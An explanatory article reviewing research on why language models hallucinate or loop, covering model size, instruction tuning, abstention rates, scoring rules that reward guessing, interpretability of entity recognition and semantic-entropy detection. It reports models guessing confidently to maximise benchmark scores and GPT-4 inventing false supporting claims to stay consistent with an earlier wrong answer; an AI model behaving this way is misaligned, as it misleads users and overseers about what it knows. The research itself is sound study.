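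Chakrabarti answers the objection about the denominator with a second analysis, a logistic regression that estimates how the odds of a claim being supported change with its position in the answer. The effect of position was statistically significant in 20 of 22 combinations of model and test. This is good evidence that later claims are less likely to be supported, which Min and colleagues also found. It doesn't show whether the decline is faster in larger models.

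The slopes from the logistic model are a fairer measure because they are not divided by the starting error. For Qwen3 biographies, the decline in log-odds grew from 0.72 in the smallest model to 1.78 at 4 billion parameters, then was 1.12, 1.09 and 1.65 in the three larger models. On LongFact++, a broader set of prompts, the decline similarly grew from 0.40 to 1.00 at 4 billion, then was 0.98, 0.81 and 1.14. The decline becomes steeper up to about 4 billion parameters, with no clear trend after that. Comparing the two OLMo models gives opposite results on the two sets of prompts.

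A related result from Chakrabarti has the same problem. Chakrabarti reports that one false claim makes another more likely, and that the effect grows with model size. In answers that mixed true and false claims, the smallest Qwen3 model made a false claim 80% of the time after a false one and 74% of the time after a true one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 50% and 29%. The ratio of the two rates rose from 1.08 to 1.71. The gap between them grew from 6 points in the smallest model to 20 in the next smallest, then stayed at about 21. Most of the later growth in the ratio therefore came from the falling base rate of false claims.

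The estimated number of unsupported facts per biography, in the last column of the table, is a more direct measure of whether larger models invent more. It peaked at 5.5 in the 1.7-billion model and was about half that in the two largest. Larger Qwen3 models wrote more facts than the smallest, but their accuracy improved enough to outweigh this. They also gave more responses with no factual claim, between 11% and 14% at the three largest sizes. The rise in hallucinations across Pythia models may therefore reverse once models know enough about the subject or decline to answer often enough.

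### Size and things that do not exist

More knowledge of real people does not help a model answer questions about invented ones. In Jung and Gonen's tests on made-up terms and names, larger Qwen3 models generally hallucinated less up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion model did worse than the 14-billion one on every type of question. On questions about where an invented entity was located or took place, the hallucination rate fell from 33% at 1.7 billion parameters to 16% at 14 billion, then rose to 43% at 32 billion. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters did worse than the 8-billion version on seven of eight question types. These are instruction-tuned models that can decline to answer, so the results measure how often they accept a false premise, not how many items they can invent.

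*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports a different pattern for Llama 3.1. On questions about non-existent entities, the 8-billion-parameter model invented an answer 40% of the time, the 70-billion model 50% and the 405-billion model 27%. Models in the GLM family had low rates at every size tested, and model family mattered more than size.

Size also helps with some impossible requests more than others. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tests models with prompts that ask for code that cannot work. When the task was impossible in theory, the hallucination rate fell from 84% in the smallest group of models to 32% in the largest. When the prompt named a plausible but non-existent JavaScript or Rust package, even the largest models treated it as real 85% of the time. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which differ mainly in size, had the same overall hallucination rate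 of 46%. A model can sometimes work out that a task is impossible, but it can't tell from a plausible name alone that a package doesn't exist.

### Is Pythia typical?

Most of the evidence for a steady trend with size comes from the Pythia models, so the trend could be specific to that family. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) compared 17 models on a very simple form of repetition. Each run starts with two random tokens. The model adds its most probable next token, the program keeps only the last two tokens, and the process repeats. Vera Zúñiga counted how many of 96 such runs settle on a single token that repeats forever.

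In the four Pythia models tested, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, between 37% and 80% of runs did so, almost always on the newline character. In three GPT-Neo models, from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, no more than about 5% did. The two larger GPT-Neo models often reached the newline too, but then moved on to another token. The same laboratory trained both families on the same text collection, the Pile. Neither the training text nor the number of parameters can fully explain the difference. Eight of the 17 models showed the same kind of behaviour, so Pythia is not unusual.

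This test is very narrow. It uses no prompt, generates no ordinary text, and lets the model see only two tokens at a time. When Vera Zúñiga let models see 16 tokens, the effect disappeared in four of six models, and adding nine tokens of earlier text could also change the result. Nobody has established how the measure relates to repetition in real output. The test gives a reason to doubt that Pythia represents all models, but it does not show that GPT-Neo would repeat fewer manga titles. Running the list prompts on several sizes of GPT-Neo would test that directly.

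### More candidates, later repetition

A simpler explanation for the Pythia results is also possible. Larger models may know more plausible candidates and therefore take longer to run out of them. This is an inference that none of these studies tested.

A large model has probably learned more about manga and its titles than a small one. On the Tanemura prompt, it might write eight plausible titles before it starts repeating them, while a small model might start after four. Both would invent titles and then repeat them, but in a list of 25, the larger model would produce more hallucinations and fewer repetitions. Longer training could have the same effect by giving a model more plausible titles to write.

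Ivgi and colleagues could reply that producing more plausible candidates is part of what they mean by a more complex fallback. The two accounts still lead to different predictions when the supply of candidates is fixed. Suppose someone asked both models for 25 days of the week on which Tanemura published a manga. Both should know all seven days. If the supply of candidates explains the difference, both should start repeating at about line 8. If larger models have a stronger tendency to invent, they should still repeat less, perhaps by adding dates or made-up days.

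## What does instruction tuning change?

Instruction tuning makes a model repeat itself less. When the model is uncertain, the responses encouraged during tuning largely determine whether it outputs a made-up answer or "I don't know" instead.

Developers usually tune a base model in two ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce example answers to requests. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A tuned model keeps most of what its base version learned from ordinary text, so differences between the two mostly reflect changes in how the model responds rather than in what it knows.

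### Base and tuned versions compared

Ivgi and colleagues gave the TriviaFacts and Qampari prompts to base models and their tuned versions. On average, the tuned versions repeated fewer items and hallucinated more. The change was modest in Dolly, the tuned version of Pythia. It was much larger in OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3, which had more tuning and whose proportion of hallucinations almost doubled. More tuning may therefore have a larger effect, although these model families also differ in their original training.

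Part of the fall in repetition may come from tuned models ending their answers sooner. Repetitions occur mostly at the end of a list, so a model that stops at line 15 will repeat less for that reason alone. But stopping early can't explain why hallucinations increased.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was an exception. Its tuned version often ended the list early or changed the subject, so it gave fewer items of every kind, including correct ones. The share of those items that were hallucinations rose slightly from 48%.

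The model gave fewer hallucinations in total, but their share rose because the number of other items fell by a slightly larger proportion.

### Asking models to stop

Ivgi and colleagues tried two ways to get models to abstain. For base models, which don't reliably follow instructions, they used the three example lists from the previous section: two moons of Mars, six species in *The Lion King*, and five vegetables in a Greek salad. They introduced each as a list of 25 items but ended it after the last true one and started a new list.

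With these examples, Llama 2 and Llama 3 left up to 20 of the 25 lines blank on average. Pythia and OLMo abstained only slightly more than before and still hallucinated more than seven items per list.

The Llama models may have hallucinated less because they copied the length of the example lists, rather than because they recognised where their knowledge ended. The example lists had two to six items, and the TriviaFacts answers are short lists too. Adding an example with 20 correct items would help to separate these explanations.

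The tuned models instead received an instruction to complete the list with facts they were sure of and to stop when they could recall no more. Ivgi and colleagues report that nearly all of them hallucinated more with this instruction than without it, presumably because they were "sure" of the false items. Their chart captions describe a more mixed result, in which some models abstained slightly more often while others filled more lines and made more errors.

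The wording may be partly responsible. The instruction first told the model to complete the list, and the prompt still specified 25 items. Both conflict with the request to stop.

Ivgi and colleagues conclude that fallback behaviours are inherent in current pretrained models and unavoidable under uncertainty. Two prompts are weak evidence for such a broad claim. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that further training on human preferences might produce models that obey an instruction not to hallucinate.

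### From no answer to a wrong answer

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models on questions that call for a single response instead of a list. The models came from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience. The questions covered addition, anagrams, the location and size of cities, science, and practical tasks such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. The researchers phrased each kind of question in 15 ways.

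They sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and *avoidant*. An avoidant response gives no answer. It can be a refusal, an admission of ignorance or text unrelated to the question. Base models often produced the last kind.

Between the smallest GPT-3 and text-davinci-003, a tuned model from 2022, avoidance fell sharply and wrong answers increasingly replaced it. Avoidance rose slightly in GPT-3.5 Turbo and almost disappeared in GPT-4. Those models differ in size as well as tuning, so Zhou and colleagues also compared nine LLaMA and BLOOM models with their tuned versions, which had the same pretraining. The tuned versions gave more correct answers, but they showed much less avoidance and gave many more wrong answers.

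A drop in avoidance is different from a drop in repetition. When a model invents a manga title instead of repeating one, it still fails, but the failure is harder to notice. When it gives a wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know", it fails where it had been giving the best response it could. If the wrong answer replaces irrelevant text, the user loses nothing useful but may now believe something false.

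The avoidant category combines the last two cases. The table uses invented numbers to show how much that can hide.

| Responses to 100 questions | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 40 |
| Incorrect | 30 | 45 |
| Avoidant: irrelevant text | 45 | 3 |
| Avoidant: "I don't know" | 5 | 12 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all responses that are not correct | 38% | 75% |

The tuned model admits ignorance more than twice as often as the base model, yet its total avoidance falls from 50 responses to 15. Zhou and colleagues found that some tuned models produced less irrelevant text and admitted ignorance more often. This change was not consistent and did not make up for the overall fall in avoidance.

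The share in the last row of the table is nearly the same as the hallucination rate in *AA-Omniscience*. Zhou and colleagues found that it rose considerably as models grew and that tuning raised it further. They did not count repetition separately. A model that looped without answering would presumably count as avoidant, so we can't tell from their results how much of the fall in avoidance came from less looping.

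Models also made more mistakes on harder questions, but they rarely became much more likely to decline them. If tuning had taught the models to abstain when they lacked an answer, they would have abstained mostly on the hard questions. Some of these failures came from lacking a skill, such as adding very long numbers, rather than a fact, but the same argument applies.

Zhou and colleagues asked participants to judge the models' outputs, and at most levels of difficulty the participants did not reliably catch the errors. They rarely accepted wrong answers as correct on easy additions and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check.

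Zhou and colleagues suggest that the rise in wrong answers may come from what developers were aiming for, since tuning had usually penalised answers that hedged or sounded uncertain. They compared finished models, so they could not test this by changing the tuning. They later collected dozens of examples of similar problems in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but selected examples can't show how common the problems were.

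### The default answer to an unfamiliar question

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tuned copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model, varying how the training treated questions that the base model could not answer.

Suppose the tuning data includes a question about who wrote an obscure novel, along with the correct answer. On their account, if the base model already connects the book with its author, tuning can strengthen that connection. If it doesn't, the model has little to connect the name to, but it can still learn to answer such questions by confidently giving a name. When it is later asked about another unfamiliar novel, it gives a plausible name, so tuning on correct answers can teach a model to hallucinate.

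Kang and colleagues call the learned response an intelligent "blind guess". Formally, it is the distribution P of responses that minimises

Σ L(P, sᵢ)

over the unfamiliar training examples. Here sᵢ is the training signal for example i, either a target answer or a reward function, and L is the loss, which measures how badly the responses match that signal. P does not depend on the question, so the blind guess is the same for every unfamiliar question.

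A multiple-choice experiment tested this directly by tuning two models on different data. In the first model's data, the correct answers were spread evenly over the letters A to D. In the second's, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly, but those to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread, while the second's approached half B and half C. The correct letter is unrelated to a question's subject, so the second model must have learned this pattern from its unfamiliar training examples.

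The next experiment used TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. To find which questions were unfamiliar to the base model, Kang and colleagues sampled 12 of its answers to each question and counted how many were wrong. They then tuned three models.

| Labels in the tuning data | Behaviour as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| Correct answers to every question | More wrong answers |
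| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | More "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" labels, but not matched to unfamiliar questions | No change in how often it said "I don't know" |

The third model is a control. Its tuning data included "I don't know" as often as the second model's did, but it didn't learn when to give that answer. Admissions of ignorance therefore have to be paired with questions that the particular base model can't answer, and those questions differ from one model to another. Tuning data that suits a large, knowledgeable model could train a smaller one to make up answers.

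### When guessing pays

In reinforcement learning, the model has no example answer to copy, so its default response depends on the rewards. Kang and colleagues gave a model +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining also earned −3 in one version and 0 in the other.

A blind guess on a four-choice question is right a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is 0.25(2) + 0.75(−3) = −1.75. Guessing is better than abstaining if abstaining earns −3, and worse if it earns 0. More generally, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3.

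| Chance of being right | Expected reward for answering | Better choice if abstaining earns −3 | Better choice if abstaining earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −2.95 | Answer | Abstain |
| 25% | −1.75 | Answer | Abstain |
| 60% | 0 | Answer | Equal |
| 90% | 1.5 | Answer | Answer |

If abstaining carries the same penalty as a mistake, answering is better whenever there is any chance of being right, but if abstaining carries no penalty, answering is worthwhile only when that chance is above 60%.

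The trained models behaved as this calculation predicts. Both tended to answer familiar questions correctly. As questions became less familiar, the first guessed more often and the second abstained more often. The same thing happened on TriviaQA, which has no fixed set of answer choices, so a guess is much less likely to be right.

Kang and colleagues' results are a problem for the claim that a model's strength determines its fallback behaviour. Ivgi and colleagues count instruction tuning as one way to make a model stronger. But the models that Kang and colleagues tuned had the same number of parameters and the same pretraining, and some hallucinated where others abstained. Kang and colleagues' account could also explain why tuned models repeat less, since example answers written for tuning rarely contain loops. This explanation for repetition is an inference, because they did not measure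 it.

Language models can hallucinate before any instruction tuning. The larger Pythia base models, for example, generated fictitious manga titles for an artist who doesn't exist. Kang and colleagues show that tuning can strengthen this tendency or replace it with abstention.

Long answers are harder to reward correctly. Developers often use a second model, called a *reward model*, to score answers, and this model can also lack the relevant facts. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether an answer was true. The models tended to rate unfamiliar answers as true when all the unfamiliar examples in their training were true, and as false when all those examples were false.

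A reward model that overrates unfamiliar claims would reward a language model for inventing claims unfamiliar to both models. Kang and colleagues found that scores that were too high did more harm than scores that were too low, so they built "conservative" reward models that avoid overrating unfamiliar claims. Language models trained with these wrote more accurate biographies and plot summaries than those trained with standard reward models.

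### How often current models abstain

If tuning inevitably caused hallucination, knowledgeable tuned models should rarely abstain. This was broadly true of many models in late 2025. When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* that November, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then took first place, answering 53% of the questions correctly but with a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

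The best results are now very different. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists a hallucination rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, as of early November 2026. The test also gives a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which readers can use to work out the unlisted figures.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
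|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (first version of the test) | 53% | 41% | 6% | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

The figures are rounded, and some come from combining the published scores. Carbon answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1, but it gave less than a quarter as many wrong answers because it declined far more often. Argon declined even more often. Its net score was at most 46, which means it answered less than half of the questions correctly.

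The first row comes from an easier set of questions, because Artificial Analysis later removed those that most models could answer. This difference probably explains little of the fall in Google's hallucination rates. The rate ignores correct answers, so removing questions that models usually get right should barely affect it.

A low rate does not require a large model or much knowledge, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. In an earlier 2026 version of Artificial Analysis's results, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, ranked first with a rate of 1%. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reported that in March 2026, xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate on record, 22%, while trailing the leading models in general ability. Carbon's result is impressive because it combines a low rate with correct answers to 59% of the questions.

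Other tests give similar results. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got 70.2% of the questions right on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions. That score doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions, but a harder test in 12 languages does. On that test, the model answered "Unsure" 55.2% of the time and was wrong only 12.1% of the time.

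Newer models don't always abstain more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to outside sources. It gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, so its net score barely changed. Two months earlier, however, Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6.

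Tuning does not inherently shift models toward hallucination. Kang and colleagues showed this causally by changing the labels and rewards, which changed the models' behaviour. The current results show that models which know a great deal can also abstain often, but they are weaker evidence about the cause because they compare finished models without their base versions, and the developers may have changed much more than the rewards. The fall in repetition looks more like a general effect of tuning, although the evidence comes mostly from the older models that Ivgi and colleagues tested.

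It is also easier to get a model to abstain on short questions, where it chooses once between answering and declining. In a long answer, it has to leave out each detail it can't support. *HalluHard* tests this with conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. Searching cut false references in the research questions from 38.6% to 7%, but 29.5% of the claims still went beyond what their sources supported.

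## Why does an uncertain model invent an answer?

A model that lacks a fact still has to divide its probability among the possible continuations. If nothing in its training text distinguishes the true continuation from the false ones, most of that probability goes to the false ones. Later training can teach the model to decline to answer, but most tests give no credit for declining. Kalai and colleagues put both arguments in mathematical form.

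### Telling valid text from invalid text

Kalai and colleagues argue that writing valid statements is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that reliably writes valid statements must give them more probability than invalid ones, so anyone could use its probabilities to tell the two apart. If valid and invalid statements can't be reliably told apart, then the model must sometimes write invalid ones.

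The argument starts from a finite set of plausible texts, made up of valid texts V and errors E. |V| and |E| are the numbers of each. The sorting test takes half its examples from the training distribution, which the theory assumes to be free of errors, and half at random from E. A program labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of test examples that the program mislabels. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

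Suppose the texts are the 365 possible birthdays of one person, and a model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the program labels every date invalid. It is wrong only about the true date, but the true date makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365. Both round to 99.7%.

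A badly calibrated model can avoid errors without violating the bound. For example, a model that always answered "I don't know" would never make an error, and if the training text always gave a date, its δ would be 1 and the bound would fall below zero. Training on text discourages such poor calibration, because whenever δ is not zero, scaling the above-threshold probabilities up or down would bring the model closer to the training data. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect base models to hallucinate, but they do not consider hallucinations inevitable in general, since a program that looked up a fixed set of answers and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate.

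### Birthdays that appear only once

How often a base model is uncertain depends on what its training data leaves out. Kalai and colleagues use the facts that appear exactly once in the data to estimate how much is missing.

Suppose the training data contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, with 200 people mentioned once each and 40 famous people mentioned 20 times each. The *singleton rate*, the share of mentions whose subject appears only once, is 200/1,000, or 20%. Deleting one mention at random would therefore have a 20% chance of removing its subject from the data. This suggests that about 20% of new mentions from the same source should concern people who are not in the training data. Other people's birthdays do not help to predict theirs, so a calibrated base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

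The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people, and in this example the people mentioned once make up 83% of everyone in the data. The model's errors need not be about those people, because a model can memorise a fact from a single sentence. Their number only helps estimate how many other people are missing from the data.

The peer-reviewed version of the argument, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gives the full bound for facts with no pattern:

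err ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

This lower bound on the error rate holds with a probability of at least 99%. Here s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is 7.7% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. The simple 20% rule is therefore an approximation for very large datasets. The bound can't be raised much, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate comes close to s. They report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the relationship between the singleton rate and the error rate.

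Country capitals fit the theory well, since they appear many times and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles fit less well, because models have often invented them even though most publications appear in several places, which implies a low singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" discusses errors that involve no missing fact. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide most of the letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. These errors limit the hypothesis of Ivgi and colleagues, because a model can produce a plausible falsehood even when the question contains everything it needs.

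### Why the theory does not predict loops

The theory considers only plausible texts, so it excludes a page that repeats "Volans" forty times. Kalai and colleagues note that the bound still holds if nonsense is included and counted as error. It then sets a minimum for nonsense and falsehood combined, which a model could meet by inventing dates or by repeating one word until it reaches the output limit.

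The bound therefore supports the claim that missing knowledge causes failures, but it does not predict which failure will appear. It also counts an answer as one error whether it contains one falsehood or 25. Ivgi and colleagues studied how the 25 lines of a list divide between hallucination and repetition, which a theory of single answers cannot explain.

### When a test rewards guessing

Tuning could in principle remove the errors that a base model makes, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, so a guess can raise the score and never lower it. Guessing was also the better strategy when Kang and colleagues penalised mistakes and abstentions equally. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for declining and one gave a little. On SimpleQA, more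 than three quarters of the answers from OpenAI's o4-mini were wrong, yet it had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which declined more often and made far fewer errors.

They propose telling the model the penalty for a mistake in the question itself. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The table shows the result for an answer that is 60% likely to be right.

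| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

(The 2025 version of the paper mistakenly gives the penalty at 75% as 2.) Kang and colleagues' 60% threshold follows the same rule, since the penalty for a mistake there was 1.5 times the reward for a correct answer.

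The 2026 paper tests how scoring affects whether a simple safeguard seems worthwhile. A model answers each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice and declines to answer if the two answers are inconsistent. The percentages of wrong answers below come from subtracting the published scores, so they may be off by a point.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
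| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the safeguard reduced wrong answers by 30 points and correct answers by 7, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions included the scoring rule, the version with the safeguard scored higher for every model and penalty. When there was no penalty for wrong answers, that version chose the better of its two answers instead of declining.

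This is good evidence that accuracy scores favour guessing, but it does not show how much of the guessing in finished models comes from developers pursuing those scores. Kang and colleagues' experiments are closer to a causal test.

Telling the models about the penalty was not enough to make them cautious. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. They either misjudged their chances of being right or had a tendency to answer that the instruction did not overcome.

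### Recognising a name

To decline to answer at the right times, a model needs an internal state that differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found such a difference in Gemma 2 2B and 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Researchers used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of them active at a time. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One component was active mostly on known names, such as LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. Another was active mostly on unknown ones, such as the invented player Wilson Brown and the invented film *20 Angry Men*.

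Changing these components affected how the models answered. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, strengthening the unknown-name component made the model decline nearly every question about unknown entities, and even one about a famous player. Removing that component's effect from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name component made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, although it reduced refusals only slightly overall. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The changes were also about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point, so they show what the components can do more clearly than how much they usually contribute.

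Ferrando and colleagues found that the base model has components that signal when a name is unfamiliar, even before any tuning to decline questions. A base model can therefore detect an unfamiliar name and still invent a fact about it. Tuning appears to connect that signal to a refusal, which fits Kang and colleagues' finding that a model learns its default response to unfamiliar questions from its tuning data.

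The unknown-name component also interferes with recall. Normally, the model gathers information about a name at the name's last token, and later parts of the network, called *attention heads*, carry the relevant fact to where the answer begins. These heads drew less on unknown names than on known ones, and strengthening the component made them draw less on known names too. If the model answers anyway, it presumably has to rely on the form of the question, which indicates that the answer is a city or a year, but not which one.

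Circuit tracing, which follows how components influence one another on a particular prompt, suggests a more detailed mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Components that promote declining to answer seem to be active by default in any conversation, and components for familiar people and subjects suppress them. Michael Jordan's name triggers this suppression, but the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin does not, so the model declines to name Batkin's sport. When researchers strengthened the components for familiar subjects, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin. It also invented a sport, pickleball, when completing a sentence about him outside a conversation.

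The same mechanism may explain some hallucinations about real people. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. His name weakly activated the components for familiar subjects, which suppressed the model's tendency to decline even though it did not have the answer. When experimenters suppressed those components strongly enough, the model declined. Tests with invented names, such as the Tanemura prompt, would miss this kind of error because it occurs only when the model recognises the name.

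This account is incomplete and based on a few prompts. The experimenters had to change the components far beyond their normal levels, and activating the unfamiliar-name components did not make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan. Itai and colleagues' 2026 results on Qwen3-4B also suggest that the mechanism is not specific to missing knowledge, because changing one reason for declining to answer affected the others.

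### How one invention leads to the next

Once a model has given a wrong answer, that answer becomes part of the text it continues. Zhang, Press and colleagues tested the consequences with ChatGPT and GPT-4 in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They asked 500 questions of each of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities.

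The models nearly always answered "yes" or "no" before showing any working. GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime and explained that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. In a new conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. Across the three tests, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false supporting claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models made these claims to stay consistent with their opening answer. They argue that the questions need several steps of computation, which a model cannot do before its first token, so the opening answer is often wrong. The recognition rates may be somewhat too high. In the prime-number test, the right reply to every follow-up question about a factor was "no", so a model inclined to say "no" would also have scored well.

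Asking the models to think step by step greatly reduced the errors and removed them entirely on the senator questions, but about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a false claim of the same kind. Raising the temperature made little difference. These models are now old, and a reasoning model would work through such questions before answering. The result still matters here because the supporting claims did not come from missing knowledge. The models could reject the same claims when shown them alone.

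Chakrabarti examined what happens to a model's probabilities at the start of its first false claim in a longer answer. The study compared Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with a stronger model, Qwen3 14B. For each candidate token x, it computed

log p_M(x) − log p_R(x)

where p_M is the model's probability for the token and p_R is the stronger model's. The average measures how much the two models disagree, and the spread measures how much that disagreement varies between tokens. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model in *nats*, which are like bits but use natural logarithms. The half-life is the number of tokens it took for half of the rise to disappear.

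| Measure | Before the false claim | At its start | After settling | Half-life in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.57 | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.2 |
| Average disagreement | 0.29 | 1.19 | 0.38 | 2.8 |
| Spread of disagreement | 0.75 | 1.51 | 0.82 | 4.4 |

Entropy jumped when the model chose an unsupported detail, then fell back almost immediately. The increase had a half-life of 0.2 to 0.9 tokens across the four models, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 tokens for the spread. This makes sense if the invented detail is hard to choose but easy to continue from. A model may give Osaka and Nagoya similar probabilities as a birthplace, but once it has written "Nagoya", the next words are easy to predict.

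The contrast is smaller than it first appears, because entropy settled slightly above its earlier level and its lasting rise was proportionally about as large as the spread's. The disagreement also faded within a few words. In a related experiment, Qwen3 8B made about one claim every 30 tokens. With a half-life of 4.4 tokens, less than 1% of the initial rise would remain after 30 tokens. When Chakrabarti used DeepSeek-V3 as the stronger model, the spread had an average half-life of only 1.5 tokens. The disagreement does persist, but it seems to fade too quickly to explain on its own why false claims tend to follow one another.

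To test for a causal link, Chakrabarti used a stronger model to reduce the spread while keeping the average disagreement fixed. This cut false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. Increasing the spread did not help in the Qwen3 and OLMo models, which suggests that the improvement did not come just from disturbing the text. But the figures are for the best setting in each model, chosen afterwards, and some are based on about 20 answers.

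Another version of the experiment changed only the words between two consecutive false claims, and prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. That result is harder to interpret because Chakrabarti had selected answers in which the second claim was false, so any change that led to a different claim could only improve the score. In ordinary answers that mixed true and false claims, Qwen3 8B followed a false claim with another false one 50% of the time. After the intervention, between 61% and 67% of the selected second claims were still false.

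### Why hallucinations are harder to detect than loops

A program can find most loops by comparing lines of text, without knowing anything about the subject. But a false birthplace looks just like a true one, so a program has to check an outside source or look for signs of uncertainty in the model to find the error.

Some of those signs are internal. Ferrando and colleagues found a component in an instruction-tuned Gemma model whose activity tended to differ between questions the model was about to answer correctly and questions it was about to get wrong. Its activity could be used to tell a question of one kind from a question of the other about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

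Other methods need only the model's answers. Kuhn and colleagues introduced one of these, *semantic entropy*, in 2023. It samples several answers to the same question and groups them by meaning, so "born in Tokyo" and "a native of Tokyo" count as the same. It then applies the entropy formula to the share of answers in each group. A high value suggests that the model is guessing. If ten answers divide into five for Tokyo, three for Osaka and two for Kyoto, the semantic entropy is 1.03 nats. If all ten are Tokyo, it is zero, even if Tokyo is wrong.

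Chakrabarti adapted the method to single claims in long answers. For each claim, a separate language model judged whether each of 25 other answers to the same prompt supported it, contradicted it or did neither. False claims that directly followed another false claim had 28% to 34% lower semantic entropy than the first false claim in a run. For Qwen3 8B, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats. A detector with a fixed entropy threshold would therefore tend to miss more of the later claims, which were also nearly four times as common as the first ones.

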